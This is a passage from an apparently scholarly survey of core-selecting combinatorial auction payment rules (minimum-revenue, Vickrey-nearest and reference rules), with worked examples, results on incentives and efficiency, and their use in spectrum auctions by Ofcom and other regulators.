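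Minimum-revenue payments are always bidder-optimal, because lowering one payment without raising another would lower the total. But bidder-optimal payments do not always have the smallest total. Day and Raghavan show this in an example with three items, A, B and C, and eight bidders. Bidders 1, 2 and 3 bid 20 each for A, B and C respectively. Bidder 4 bids 28 for A and B together, bidder 5 bids 26 for A and C together, and the other three bid 10 each for one item.

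Bidders 1, 2 and 3 win, and each has a VCG payment of 10. Bidder 4 will object unless bidders 1 and 2 pay at least 28 between them, and bidder 5 will object unless bidders 1 and 3 pay at least 26. The table compares several ways of setting the payments.

| Rule | Payments by bidders 1, 2, 3 | Deviation gains | Sum | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest total | 16, 12, 10 | 6, 2, 0 | 8 | 6 |
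| Smallest largest gain (Threshold) | 14, 14, 12 | 4, 4, 2 | 10 | 4 |
| Largest product of the winners' profits | 15.7, 12.3, 10.3 | 5.7, 2.3, 0.3 | 8.3 | 5.7 |
| Pay-as-bid | 20, 20, 20 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 10 |

Payments of 14, 14 and 12 are bidder-optimal, since no winner could pay less without another paying more, but their total is not the lowest possible. If bidder 1 pays one unit more, bidders 2 and 3 can each pay one unit less, because the extra unit counts against both bidder 4's offer and bidder 5's. Doing this twice gives payments of 16, 12 and 10, and bidder 3 can then go no lower because it has reached its VCG payment. The total falls from 40 to 38, but the largest gain rises from 4 to 6. In the exchanges, Threshold minimised the largest gain without raising the total. In a one-sided auction, the designer may have to choose between minimising the largest gain and minimising the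 total.

Day and Raghavan minimise the total gain from misreporting, and use the largest single gain only to decide among payments with the same total. They concede that the choice among bidder-optimal payments is "by its very nature a matter of taste", and that one could reasonably put the largest gain first. They also support the total with an argument about collusion. Suppose the auction would charge 14, 14 and 12, and the winners agree to bid exactly 16, 12 and 10. Any core-selecting auction then charges those amounts, because no core payment exceeds a bid and none of these can fall without an objection. Bidders 2 and 3 each save 2, and each secretly pays 1 to bidder 1, which ends up no worse off.

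After these side payments the winners have actually paid 14, 13 and 11. Bidders 1 and 2 have paid 27 for items for which bidder 4 offered 28, so the true outcome is outside the core although the public one is inside it. If the auction charges 16, 12 and 10 from the start, the winners have no reason to arrange a move to any other core outcome. An auctioneer who fears collusion among winners therefore has a good reason to prefer the smallest total. This does not show that the sum of the gains predicts misreporting by bidders acting alone better than the largest gain does. The 2001 simulations had found that how a fixed total was divided could matter a great deal.

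Before this work, designers had given less attention to which bidder-optimal payments an auction reached. Ausubel and Milgrom's 2001 draft described the outcome of straightforward bidding in their ascending auction as the core point with the lowest revenue, while the abstract of the 2002 article calls it only a point in the core. Day and Raghavan treat the proxy auction as ending at some bidder-optimal outcome, and propose minimising total payments as a way to choose among the outcomes it might reach.

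### When the rule gives the VCG payments

In the core, no bidder pays less than its VCG payment. If the VCG payments are in the core, they are therefore the unique core payments with the smallest total. Every bidder-optimal rule then charges them, and every deviation gain is zero. Day and Milgrom conclude that truthful bidding is in this case an ex post equilibrium, meaning no bidder would want to change its truthful bid even after seeing everyone else's truthful bids.

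With a single item, the minimum-revenue rule is the second-price auction. If the two highest bids are 10 and 6, any price from 6 to 10 is in the core. The minimum-revenue rule charges 6, so the winner has nothing to gain from misreporting, while pay-as-bid charges 10, so the winner could gain 4. With many items, the minimum-revenue rule also leaves nothing to gain when the items are substitutes for every bidder. The auctioneer does not have to know in advance whether they are, because the rule charges the VCG payments unless, given the submitted bids, some group would object to them.

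### Finding the payments without listing every group

An auction with eight bidders has 255 possible groups of bidders, and one with forty has more than a trillion. Each group adds an inequality to the definition of the core, and to write it down the auctioneer has to work out the best way of dividing the items within the group. A large auction has too many inequalities to list, so Day and Raghavan's method, core constraint generation, finds only the few needed to compute the payments.

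It helps to write the core in terms of payments. For a group C of bidders, the core condition becomes

total payments of the winners outside C ≥ w(C) − value that C's members receive in the chosen allocation

where w(C) is the most that the members of C could obtain if they had the seller to themselves. The right-hand side is the loss that the other winners inflict on C. When only one winner is outside C, the condition is that this winner pays at least its VCG payment. Prasad and colleagues therefore describe core payments as "group VCG prices".

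The method starts from the efficient allocation and the VCG payments, and then repeats three steps:

1. Find the group that could offer the seller the most, given the current payments.
2. If that offer is no higher than current revenue, stop, because the payments are in the core. Otherwise add the inequality for this one group to a list.
3. Find the payments with the smallest total that satisfy every inequality on the list, and go back to the first step.

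A losing bidder would contribute up to its full bid to a rival group's offer, but a current winner would join the group only if it kept at least its present profit. To find the most dissatisfied group, the auctioneer therefore subtracts each winner's present profit from all of that winner's bids and again solves the ordinary problem of finding the best allocation. The solution gives the group and the size of its offer.

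In the example with eight bidders, the three winners' VCG payments are 10 each, so revenue is 30. Each winner has a profit of 10, so the auctioneer reduces its bid of 20 to 10 when looking for a better offer. The best offer combines bidder 4's 28 for A and B with bidder 3's 10 for C. This total of 38 exceeds the revenue of 30, so the auctioneer requires bidders 1 and 2 to pay at least 28 together. Dividing the increase equally between them gives payments of 14, 14 and 10.

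The winners' bids now count as 14, 14 and 10. Bidder 5, with 26 for A and C, and bidder 2, with 14 for B, can together offer 40, which is more than the current revenue of 38. The auctioneer therefore also requires bidders 1 and 3 to pay at least 26 together. The smallest total that meets both requirements is still 38. Several sets of payments add up to this total and meet the requirements, and the set that minimises the largest gain from misreporting is 16, 12 and 10. No group can now offer more than 38, so the method stops after using two of the 255 inequalities.

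The answer is the same as if the auctioneer had listed every inequality. The payments have the smallest total among those that satisfy the listed inequalities. They also satisfy the remaining ones, and adding those could not lower the total. The method must stop eventually because there are finitely many groups, but there is no guarantee that it will stop soon.

Each search for a dissatisfied group is as hard as finding the efficient allocation, a problem for which no known method is fast in every case. Day and Raghavan, in *Computing Core Payments in Combinatorial Auctions*, note that no method can avoid this difficulty, because finding a core outcome is hard whenever finding the efficient allocation is. Their method needed few searches in tests on auctions with up to 128 items and 500 bids. In a small example with four bidders, simulating the proxy auction bid by bid took 3,100 rounds and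 the fastest improved version took 15, while constraint generation adjusted the payments once. By late 2007 the British regulator Ofcom had tested the algorithm and planned to use a version of it in its spectrum auctions.

### Equilibria when bidders know one another's values

The deviation gains are what one bidder can get by misreporting while the others' bids stay fixed. If every bidder acts on this incentive, their bids have to be best replies to one another. Day and Milgrom solved this problem under full information, where every bidder knows all the values.

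Day and Milgrom prove that, for any bidder-optimal outcome under the true values, it is an equilibrium of every core-selecting auction for each bidder to truncate its bid by the profit it would earn in that outcome. The resulting allocation is efficient, and each bidder earns the profit by which it truncated. They assume that the auctioneer breaks ties in favour of the allocation with the higher true value, which is nearly the same as letting the winners bid slightly more.

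In the two-item example, one bidder-optimal outcome has bidders 2 and 3 paying 3 and 7, with profits of 7 and 3. Bidder 2 then bids 3, bidder 3 bids 7, and bidder 1, which earns nothing, bids its full 10. Bidders 2 and 3 together match bidder 1's bid and win. Their payments must total at least 10 and cannot exceed their bids, so they pay exactly 3 and 7. Bidder 2 would lose if it bid less, and would still pay at least 3 if it bid more, because bidder 3 pays at most 7. Bidder 1 could win only by paying at least 10 for a pair it values at 10.

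These bids are an equilibrium and the allocation is efficient under both payment rules, although the sum of the gains from deviating from truthful bids is 10 with minimum-revenue payments and 20 with pay-as-bid. The efficiency comes from all the bidders knowing enough to lower their bids by amounts that fit together, not from small deviation gains.

That knowledge is a strong requirement. Each bidder has to know its own equilibrium profit, and all of them have to aim at the same equilibrium. Suppose bidder 2 aims for an outcome where it pays 3 and bidder 3 pays 7, while bidder 3 aims for the reverse. Both bid 3, so bidder 1 wins both items with its bid of 10, and the items produce a value of 10 instead of 20. Bidders who do not know one another's values have no obvious way to prevent this, and Day and Milgrom stress that their equilibrium does not extend to that case.

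Even under full information, bidders may reach other equilibria. Beck and Ott (2014) found that any assignment of the items, with any payments that leave no bidder with a loss, can be an equilibrium outcome of a bidder-optimal core-selecting auction. For example, suppose bidder 1 bids 100 for the pair and the others bid nothing. Bidder 1 wins and pays nothing under the minimum-revenue rule. Bidder 2 would have to pay at least 100 to take an item, so nobody wants to change its bid, even though the items go to the wrong bidder.

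This is not an equilibrium under pay-as-bid, because bidder 1 would have to pay its bid of 100. Beck and Ott show more generally that every equilibrium of the pay-as-bid auction is also an equilibrium of the bidder-optimal auctions, which have additional equilibria. Bidding ten times one's value is dangerous, since bidder 1 would lose heavily if the others bid a total of 90. Ott and Beck (2013), in *Incentives for Overbidding in Minimum-Revenue Core-Selecting Auctions*, nevertheless found equilibria with bids above true value in every setting they considered under full information. Some of these bring the seller more revenue than the equilibria in which bidders bid below their values.

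### Does revenue rise with the bids?

As the two-item example showed, a higher bid can lower revenue under VCG, so a seller may gain by disqualifying a bidder. Minimum-revenue core payments remove the problem in that example, because bidders 2 and 3 pay 10 in total whatever bidder 3 bids between 0 and 10. Day and Milgrom claimed that a higher bid never lowers revenue under these payments. An earlier version of the work, *Incentives in Core-Selecting Auctions* (Milgrom and Day 2006), had presented this property as a protection against sellers who manipulate bidder approval.

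Lamy (2010), in *Core-selecting package auctions: a comment on revenue-monotonicity*, showed that the claim is wrong. When at least three goods are for sale and bidders may have any preferences, no bidder-optimal core-selecting auction can guarantee that revenue never falls when bids rise. All such auctions do have this property if there are only two goods, or if the group values w(S) are submodular, which makes the payments equal to the VCG payments.

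Under the minimum-revenue rule, a seller can sometimes gain by disqualifying a bidder, as an example with three items shows. Bidder 1 bids 12 for A and bidder 2 bids 12 for B. Bidder 4 bids 10 for A and C together, and bidder 5 bids 10 for B and C together. With only these four bidders, bidders 1 and 2 win, and each must pay 10 to match a rival's offer, so the seller collects 20. If bidder 3 also bids 10 for C, it wins C, and if it pays 10, that payment alone matches bidder 4's offer and also bidder 5's. Bidders 1 and 2 then pay nothing, and the smallest core revenue is 10, so the seller would double its revenue by disqualifying bidder 3.

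Minimum revenue is w(N) minus the largest total profit that the core allows the bidders. A higher w(N) raises this difference directly, but it also relaxes the limits on profits, because a bidder's profit can be as high as w(N) − w(N without that bidder). Day and Milgrom made a small mistake in the proof by missing this second effect. They considered only the direct effect and the way a higher value for any smaller group restricts the bidders' profits. In the example, bidder 3's entry raises w(N) by 10, from 24 to 34. This allows the profits of bidders 1 and 2 to rise by 10 each, so revenue falls by 10.

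## Which minimum-revenue payment? Rules for spectrum auctions, 2009-2012

Minimising revenue determines what the winners pay in total, but often not what each of them pays. When bidders 2 and 3 must pay 10 between them in the two-item example, either could pay all of it, or they could split it in any proportion. Erdil and Klemperer (2009), in *A New Payment Rule for Core-Selecting Package Auctions*, cite experiments, modelled on real sales, in which the minimum core payments were about ten times the VCG payments. A change of rule could then shift up to 90% of the total from some winners to others. The sum of the deviation gains depends only on the total, so it cannot be used to choose between these splits.

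### The payments nearest to Vickrey

Regulators took up a proposal by Robert Day and the economist Peter Cramton, which had circulated since 2008. Day and Cramton (2012), in *Quadratic Core-Selecting Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions*, describe a calculation that picks the core payments with the smallest sum of squared deviations from a reference point, such as the VCG payments. The version that regulators adopted, the Vickrey-nearest or quadratic rule, has two steps:

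1. Find the smallest total that the winners can pay in the core.
2. Among the core payments with that total, find those that minimise the sum of (pₙ − qₙ)², where pₙ is winner n's payment and qₙ its VCG payment.

The second step always has exactly one answer, so the auctioneer has no discretion over the prices. The payments left after the first step form a convex set (a line segment when there are two winners), and a convex set has only one point closest to any given point.

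Cramton (2009), in *Spectrum Auction Design*, gives an example with unequal bidders and two licences, A and B. Bidder 1 bids 28 for A, bidder 2 bids 20 for B, and bidder 3 bids 32 for the pair. Bidder 4 bids 14 for A, and bidder 5 bids 12 for B. Bidders 1 and 2 win. Their VCG payments are 14 and 12, the losing bids for A alone and B alone.

These payments total 26, but bidder 3 offered 32, so the first step sets the total at 32. The second step divides the remaining 6 between the winners. The sum of squares is smallest when each pays 3 more, so bidder 1 pays 17 and bidder 2 pays 15, leaving them profits of 11 and 5. With two winners, the rule always splits the shortfall equally, however different their bids. Their deviation gains are therefore equal, here 3 each, and no other split would make the larger gain smaller.

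### What a bidder gains by shading a little

Erdil and Klemperer saw no clear justification for the second step, because it does not reduce the sum of the deviation gains. If nearness is the better measure of incentives, as the 2001 work on exchanges suggested, then the first step lacks justification instead.

The core payments nearest to VCG do not always have the smallest total. Suppose three winners each bid 2 for a single item, A, B or C, and a rival bids 3 for A and B together, or for B and C together. Each winner's VCG payment is 1. The smallest core total is 4, with payments of 1, 2 and 1, but the core payments nearest to VCG are 4/3, 5/3 and 4/3, which total 13/3. However, *On the Incentive to Deviate in Core Selecting Combinatorial Auctions* (2012) shows that, for one family of markets, its results on small misreports hold with or without the restriction to the smallest total.

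Their main objection to the deviation gain is that a bidder takes a large risk by trying to collect all of it. In Cramton's example without bidders 4 and 5, the bids are 28 for A, 20 for B and 32 for the pair. The VCG payments are 12 and 4, the shortfall is 16, and the winners pay 20 and 12. Bidder 1 could save almost 8 by bidding just over 12, but it would then lose the licence if bidder 2 bid 19 instead of 20.

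A small reduction is much safer. If bidder 1 bids 27 instead of 28, its own VCG payment stays at 12, but bidder 2's rises from 4 to 5 because bidder 2 has to cover more of bidder 3's 32. The shortfall drops to 15, so bidder 1's half is 7.5 and it pays 19.5 instead of 20. Bidder 1 saves half a unit for each unit it shades its bid, and it can work this out without knowing exactly what bidder 2 will bid.

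With the reduction, bidder 1 loses the licence only if the two winners would have beaten bidder 3 by less than 1. Its profit would have been half that margin, so it loses less than 0.5. Suppose it thinks the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20. Shading by 1 then saves it 0.475 on average and loses it 0.0125 in profit on average. The average saving shrinks roughly in proportion to the reduction, but the average loss shrinks with its square, so a small enough reduction nearly always raises expected profit.

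Erdil and Klemperer therefore measure the incentive to misreport at the truth. A bidder's marginal incentive to deviate is

limit, as ε goes to 0, of (largest profit increase from changing its bid by at most ε) / ε

when all bids start out truthful. For a winner whose payment rises with its bid, this is the rate at which the payment falls as the bid falls. In the three-bidder example the Vickrey-nearest rule gives each winner a marginal incentive of 1/2, a sum of 1. The VCG payments always give zero, and pay-as-bid gives each winner 1.

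In Cramton's original example, with all five bidders, neither winner has a marginal incentive to misreport under the Vickrey-nearest rule. Bidder 5's offer of 12 keeps bidder 2's VCG payment at 12 until bidder 1 bids less than 20, so bidder 1 saves nothing unless it cuts its bid by more than 8. The rule is therefore most open to small misreports when few losing bidders compete for the single items.

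### Reference rules

The remedy is a reference rule, which picks the minimum-revenue core payments closest to a reference point that does not depend on the winners' bids. The designer may base this point on the losing bids, outside information, or a principle such as equal prices for identical licences.

In the three-bidder example, suppose the reference payments are 16 each, half of bidder 3's offer. Bidders 1 and 2 bid more than that, so each pays 16. If either lowers its bid by 1, its payment stays the same, so its marginal incentive is zero. Ausubel and Milgrom's proxy auction would charge the same amounts here. Other authors have since simplified the idea by setting the reference point at zero, which also gives 16 each. Prasad and colleagues use this version as a benchmark.

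A reference rule removes a winner's incentive to shade its bid slightly only if the bid is above its reference payment. Suppose bidder 2 bids 10 instead of 20. The auction cannot charge it 16, so it pays its full bid of 10 and bidder 1 pays the remaining 22. Bidder 2 now saves one unit for each unit it shades, as under pay-as-bid, while bidder 1 saves nothing by shading. The table compares the two rules when the bid for the pair is 32, with bidder 1's figure first in each cell.

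| Winning bids | Rule | Payments | Largest gains | Sum | Marginal incentives | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 and 20 | Vickrey-nearest | 20, 12 | 8, 8 | 16 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| 28 and 20 | Reference (16, 16) | 16, 16 | 4, 12 | 16 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 28 and 10 | Vickrey-nearest | 25, 7 | 3, 3 | 6 | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 |
| 28 and 10 | Reference (16, 16) | 22, 10 | 0, 6 | 6 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 28 and 20, losing bids of 14 and 12 | Vickrey-nearest | 17, 15 | 3, 3 | 6 | 0, 0 | 0 |
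| 28 and 20, losing bids of 14 and 12 | Reference (16, 16) | 16, 16 | 2, 4 | 6 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The sum of the largest gains is always the same under both rules, and the sum of the marginal incentives is sometimes lower under the reference rule. Erdil and Klemperer prove a general version for two items, with any number of bidders who want only A, only B, or only the pair. For every range of values, there is a reference rule under which the sum of marginal incentives is no higher than under the Vickrey-nearest rule for any set of values in that range. Unless competition for the single items is strong, the sum is strictly lower for some sets of values.

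Where only a tie is proved, the reference rule tosses a coin. With two winners, the minimum-revenue payments lie on a line. At one end bidder 1 pays its VCG payment and bidder 2 pays the rest, and at the other end the roles are reversed. The Vickrey-nearest payments are at the midpoint, and a regulator can match them on average, with the same marginal incentives, by tossing a coin between reference points that lead to the two ends. A regulator that knows something about the likely bids can do better by choosing the more suitable point, or one in between. If both winners are likely to bid well above their reference payments, the marginal incentives will usually be zero.

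*Shapley-Based Core-Selecting Payment Rules* (2021) generalises the mechanism for two winners facing one package bidder. If a rule projects a reference point onto the minimum-revenue core, and no winner pays its whole bid, the payments are as sensitive to a winner's bid as the reference point is. The VCG payments are a sensitive reference point because each winner's bid affects the other's VCG payment.

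A reference rule can reduce a winner's incentive to bid slightly below its value and still increase the most it can save by underbidding. Bidder 2, with a value of 20, saves nothing by cutting its bid to 16, but each further unit it cuts lowers its payment by one, up to a total saving of 12. Under the Vickrey-nearest rule it could save at most 8. The reference rule is therefore better against a cautious bidder who tries small reductions, but can be worse against a well-informed one. *Games and Meta-Games* makes a related criticism, that Erdil and Klemperer leave open what a designer should do when large misreports are the bidders' best strategy.

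The ranking also depends on adding up the bidders' incentives. Erdil and Klemperer show that, compared bidder by bidder, no minimum-revenue rule is better than another, provided a winner's payment never falls as its bid rises. Such a rule cannot lower one winner's marginal incentive everywhere without raising another's somewhere. In the table's second case, the reference rule removes bidder 1's incentive and doubles bidder 2's, which a regulator who worries about small bidders might not consider a tie.

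The reference rule does have an advantage in fairness, though. If the two licences are identical, the Vickrey-nearest rule charges 20 for one and 12 for the other, which a regulator may find hard to explain. In *New Core-Selecting Payment Rules with Better Fairness and Incentive Properties*, Lubin, Bünz and Seuken (2015) measured how evenly different rules treat bidders of different sizes. They found that the quadratic rule favours larger bidders and leaves large incentives to deviate.

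The Vickrey-nearest rule can also make bidders pay more if they merge, a problem that core payments were meant to reduce. Suppose three identical units are for sale, three bidders each value one unit at 6, and a rival values only the full set, at 12. The three bidders win, their VCG payments are zero, and each pays 4. If two of them merge, the merged firm's VCG payment is 6, and it pays 9 instead of the 8 they paid together as separate bidders. A firm that wants two units could therefore save 1 by bidding under two names. If the rule instead used a reference price of 4 a unit, the firm would pay 8 either way.

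Erdil and Klemperer do not claim that their rule gives the most efficient auction. Finding the best rule in equilibrium seemed intractable to them except in very simple cases. The Vickrey-nearest rule was best in one of those cases, though *Designing Core-Selecting Payment Rules* later found rules that beat it in equilibrium on efficiency, incentives and revenue. Like the advocates of minimising the sum, Erdil and Klemperer expect bidders to be roughly truthful when misreporting gains them little, but the two sides disagree about which gains a bidder is likely to notice.

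### Where regulators have used the rule

The Vickrey-nearest rule came into use as part of the combinatorial clock auction, which Cramton calls the package clock auction. In the clock stage, the auctioneer raises the price of each kind of licence, and bidders name the package they want at each set of prices, until demand no longer exceeds supply. The bidders then submit sealed supplementary bids on any other packages. The auctioneer picks the best allocation from all these bids and calculates base prices. Each winner now knows how much spectrum it has but not which frequencies, so in an assignment stage the winners bid for particular positions in the band and pay extra for them.

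Britain used it first for the 10, 28, 32 and 40 GHz bands, which Ofcom planned to sell in late 2007 or early 2008. The schedule *Determination of Base Price*, part of the regulations for that auction, puts the rule into law as four requirements:

1. Each winner pays at least the opening price of its package and at most its bid.
2. If every winner had lowered all its bids by the difference between its winning bid and its price, the same combination would still have won.
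3. No other prices that meet the first two requirements have a smaller total.
4. Among the prices that meet the first three, the chosen ones have the smallest "opportunity cost variance".

The second requirement is the core condition, stated as the test Day and Raghavan's algorithm uses to look for a dissatisfied group. The variance in the fourth requirement is the sum of squared differences between each winner's price and that winner's opportunity cost, c = b − (t − u), where b is the winner's bid, t is the total of the winning bids, and u is the highest total without that winner. In Cramton's example, the winning bids total 48 and the highest total without bidder 1 is 34, so bidder 1's opportunity cost is 28 − (48 − 34) = 14, which is its VCG payment.

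Cramton, who worked with Ofcom on the design, reports that the regulator applied the rule to both base prices and additional prices in its first two auctions of this type, the second for the L-band. Ofcom used it again in its 4G auction, for which *The Wireless Telegraphy (Licence Award) Regulations 2012* (2012) set the prices of particular positions in the 2.6 GHz band by requirements of the same kind. Austria's regulator, RTR, sold the 2.6 GHz band in 2010 at "minimum core prices", which it described as the lowest that the winners would jointly have had to offer, and then held a sealed-bid assignment stage. Switzerland sold its mobile bands by combinatorial clock auction in 2012. Cramton also lists plans to use the rule for 2.6 GHz licences in the Netherlands and for take-off and landing slots at New York's airports, though the United States cancelled the airport auction. *Non-decreasing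 Payment Rules for Combinatorial Auctions* (2022) reports that regulators had used the Vickrey-nearest rule in more than ten spectrum auctions, which raised over $20 billion.

Outsiders cannot tell from these sales how truthfully the companies bid, because they don't know the companies' values. Cramton ran laboratory tests on Ofcom's auction platform, with Ofcom staff as auctioneers and doctoral students trained in auction theory as bidders. A software tool showed each student how much every package was worth to them. When an activity rule tied the supplementary bids to the choices made in the clock stage, the students typically bid their full values at the end, and efficiency was close to 100%.

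That is evidence that experienced people may bid truthfully under this rule even though they could gain by shading. The tests compared two activity rules under the same payment rule, so they do not show whether the choice among core payments mattered. The students, with an average of $420 each at stake, also had less reason to look for a profitable misreport than a telephone company with a team of consultants.

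The rule was still in force in Britain in 2025, but in its auction of the 26 and 40 GHz bands, Ofcom used it only to price the positions. The main stage sold quantities of spectrum at clock prices, without package pricing. The final draft of Ofcom's *Wireless Telegraphy (Licence Award) Regulations 2025* contains the same core test, smallest total and opportunity-cost formula, now with a minimum price of zero. The version that became law, *The Wireless Telegraphy (Licence Award) Regulations 2025* (2025), has four such schedules, one for each set of positions. Ofcom's *mmWave auction design* (2023) states the core condition as a requirement that the winners' prices add up to at least as much as any alternative combination of bids.

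In October 2025, Ofcom (2025) announced that EE, O2 and VodafoneThree had each won 800 MHz in the 26 GHz band and 1 GHz in the 40 GHz band for £13 million. The three 1 GHz shares filled the 3 GHz available in the 40 GHz band, so each company needed exactly one of three positions. The positions were therefore substitutes, and the Vickrey-nearest rule and a reference rule would both have charged the VCG payments.

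Ofcom's next planned award does not require a choice among minimum-revenue payments. The draft *Wireless Telegraphy (Licence Award) Regulations 2026* offer the 1.4 GHz band as a single lot of 25 MHz, so there can be only one winner to charge.

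## Do small deviation gains make an auction efficient? 2009-2012

Regulators adopted minimum-revenue payments in the hope that bidders with little to gain from misreporting would bid almost truthfully, and that almost truthful bids would allocate the licences efficiently. The 2001 report on exchanges had asserted this connection without proving it. The argument assumes that a bidder stays honest when the gain from misreporting is smaller than the effort of finding a profitable misreport, and a short proof shows that bids close to the truth produce an allocation close to the best one. But a bidder who does find misreporting worthwhile may bid far from the truth even when the gain is small, so the argument fails.

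### When the gain is not worth the trouble

A bidder that wants to profit from misreporting has to learn what the others are likely to bid and work out a good reply. Schummer (1999), in *Almost-dominant Strategy Implementation*, built a theory on the single premise that players with little to gain from manipulation will not bother with it. He names the cost of gathering information, the cost of computation, and the guilt of a player who values honesty. Lubin and Parkes (2012), in *Approximate Strategyproofness*, turn the premise into a definition. An auction is approximately strategyproof with respect to a cost C if no bidder can gain more than C by misreporting. ("Strategyproof" is another word for DSIC.)

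If misreporting costs every bidder at least C, they all bid truthfully. The auction picks the best allocation for the submitted bids, so in this case it picks the efficient one.

To keep a bidder truthful, the gain from deviating has to stay below the cost of deviating, whatever the other bids are. In the two-item example, bidders 2 and 3 each value one item at 10. If bidder 1 bids 10 for the pair, the other two pay 5 each and could each gain 5 by deviating. If bidder 1 bids only 1, they pay 0.5 each and could each gain 0.5. A cost of 1 would therefore keep bidder 2 truthful when bidder 1 bids 1, but not when bidder 1 bids 10.

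Hiring auction theorists costs about the same whether the licences are worth ten million or ten billion, while the possible gain from deviating grows in proportion to their value. The premise is therefore most plausible in small auctions and least plausible in the spectrum sales where regulators have relied on it. Once the gain exceeds the cost, even slightly, the premise puts no limit on how far from the truth the bidder will go.

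### How much value shading can destroy

Suppose each bidder i truncates its bids by tᵢ, stopping at zero. Let vᵢ* be i's true value for the package it would win in the efficient allocation, and v̂ᵢ its true value for the package it wins in the allocation the auctioneer chooses.

The auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total bid. The winning bids therefore add up to at least as much as the bids that the efficient winners made for their efficient packages. A winner's bid is v̂ᵢ − tᵢ, and an efficient winner's bid for its efficient package is at least vᵢ* − tᵢ. So

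sum of (v̂ᵢ − tᵢ) over actual winners ≥ sum of (vᵢ* − tᵢ) over efficient winners

Rearranging gives

lost value ≤ sum of tᵢ over efficient winners − sum of tᵢ over actual winners

A bidder that wins in both allocations appears in both sums, so its tᵢ cancels. This leaves the shading of the efficient winners who drop out, minus the shading of the bidders who replace them. The lost value is therefore at most the sum of tᵢ over the efficient winners who drop out.

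In the two-item example where bidder 1 bids 10, suppose bidders 2 and 3 each truncate by 4. They bid 12 in total and still win, so no value is lost. If each truncates by 6, they bid 8 in total and bidder 1 wins. The loss is 20 − 10 = 10, and the bound is 12. If each truncates by slightly more than 5, the loss is still 10 and the bound is slightly above 10, so no better general bound exists.

The cancellation depends on truncation. A bidder that lowers its bids on different packages by different amounts, up to tᵢ, can distort the choice even if it still wins, so the bound becomes the sum of tᵢ over all efficient winners. Overbidding also adds to the possible loss. If a bidder that should lose raises all its bids by 3 and wins, the bound rises by 3.

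The same proof covers exchanges, where tᵢ is a seller's mark-up. When seller 1 in the 2001 example asks for 50, its mark-up is 40, and the lost gain of 36 is within the bound. As that example showed, more honest bidding does not always raise efficiency, but it does reduce the largest possible loss.

### A small gain and a large loss

The deviation gain limits how much a bidder can profit from misreporting, but not how far the bidder has to change its bid to earn that profit. The bound on lost value depends on the size of that change.

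Suppose bidder 1 values the pair at 1 instead of 10, and bidders 2 and 3 each still value one item at 10. The efficient allocation again gives the items to bidders 2 and 3, for a total value of 20. Their VCG payments are zero, but the core requires them to pay at least 1 in total, so the Vickrey-nearest rule charges each of them 0.5. Their deviation gains are 0.5 each and sum to 1, which is 5% of the total value, so the auction is close to truthful by this measure.

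If bidder 3 bids 10, bidder 2 can save money only by cutting its bid almost to nothing.

| Bidder 2's bid | Its payment | What it saves |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.495 |

Bidder 2's first nine units of shading save it nothing, because bidder 3's VCG payment stays at zero until bidder 2 bids less than 1. To collect nearly the whole gain of 0.5, bidder 2 must shade by nearly 10. If bidder 3 does the same, they bid 0.02 in total, and bidder 1 wins the pair with its bid of 1. The items then produce a value of 1 instead of 20, a loss of 19, although the deviation gains summed to 1.

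Lowering bidder 1's value widens the gap between the deviation gains and the possible loss. If the pair is worth 0.01 to bidder 1, the gains sum to 0.01 and the possible loss is 19.99. Therefore, no fixed multiple of the deviation gains can bound the lost value. Large gains do not imply an inefficient result either, as Day and Milgrom's full-information equilibria showed.

### What makes the bad outcome unlikely

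Two bids near zero are not an equilibrium when the bidders know one another's values. If bidder 3 bids 0.01, bidder 2 does better by bidding truthfully, which wins an item for about 0.99 and earns about 9. The bad outcome happens only if each is wrong about the other.

It also requires each of them to be very confident that the other will bid 10. Suppose bidder 2 thinks that bidder 3 will bid either 10 or almost nothing. Bidding truthfully earns bidder 2 a profit of 9.5 in the first case and about 9 in the second. Bidding almost nothing earns it about 10 in the first case and zero in the second. The near-zero bid is better on average only if bidder 2 is about 95% sure that bidder 3 will bid 10. If the two could choose only between these bids, and each randomised to leave the other indifferent, each would bid near zero one time in 19. Both would do so one time in 361, and the average loss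 would be about 0.05 out of 20.

The bad outcome is more likely when bidders are confident that the others will bid truthfully, because a bid near zero is then best. Bidders could gain this confidence from the auctioneer's assurances, from consultants who give several clients the same advice, or from watching rivals bid honestly in earlier auctions. A cautious bidder that tries only small reductions does not create this risk. Small reductions save nothing, so Erdil and Klemperer's marginal incentive is zero for both winners.

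Uncertainty restores part of the missing link between small gains and small misreports. Let D be a bidder's Vickrey payoff given the others' bids, which the bidder does not know, and suppose that it truncates by t. If D is larger than t, it still wins, and its profit is at most D. If D is smaller than t, it wins nothing. Truthful bidding would have earned it D minus its deviation gain. Truncating by t can therefore beat the truth on average only if

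expected D forfeited in the cases where D < t ≤ expected deviation gain

Suppose a bidder thinks every D between 0 and 10 is equally likely and expects a deviation gain of 0.5. Truncating by t loses t²/20 on average, so the bidder would not truncate by more than √10, or about 3.2. A bidder with the same expected gain who is certain that D is 10 loses nothing until t reaches 10. Small gains therefore limit truncation only if the bidder is unsure of D, and even then the limit tightens slowly. For the first bidder, cutting the expected gain to a quarter only halves the largest truncation worth trying.

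### Do the measures predict how traders bid?

The computer scientists Benjamin Lubin and David Parkes looked for a measure that would predict equilibrium behaviour better than the deviation gain. In *Quantifying the Strategyproofness of Mechanisms via Metrics on Payoff Distributions*, they returned to the combinatorial exchanges and payment rules of the 2001 report. They added one rule, Two Triangle, which distributes half of the surplus by the Threshold rule and the rest by the Small rule.

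Their measure compares each rule with VCG. They generate many markets and calculate, with all traders reporting truthfully, the payoff of everyone who takes part in the efficient trade. They divide each payoff by the market's total surplus and pool the results across markets. This gives one distribution of payoffs for VCG, with density h*, and one for the rule being tested, with density h. The distance between them is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

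KL = ∫ h*(x) log( h*(x) / h(x) ) dx

The measure is zero if payoffs have the same distribution under the rule as under VCG, and it grows when payoffs that are common under VCG are rare under the rule. A few traders with very large shortfalls hardly affect it, but they can determine the largest deviation gain. A designer can compute the measure without solving for an equilibrium.

To test the measure, Lubin and Parkes also needed the equilibria, which no known method can compute exactly in such markets. They approximated them by limiting how traders could misreport. In the simplest version, as in the 2001 simulations, every trader misreported all its values by the same percentage. In others, they sorted traders into two or three classes by how highly they valued trades, and each class had its own percentage.

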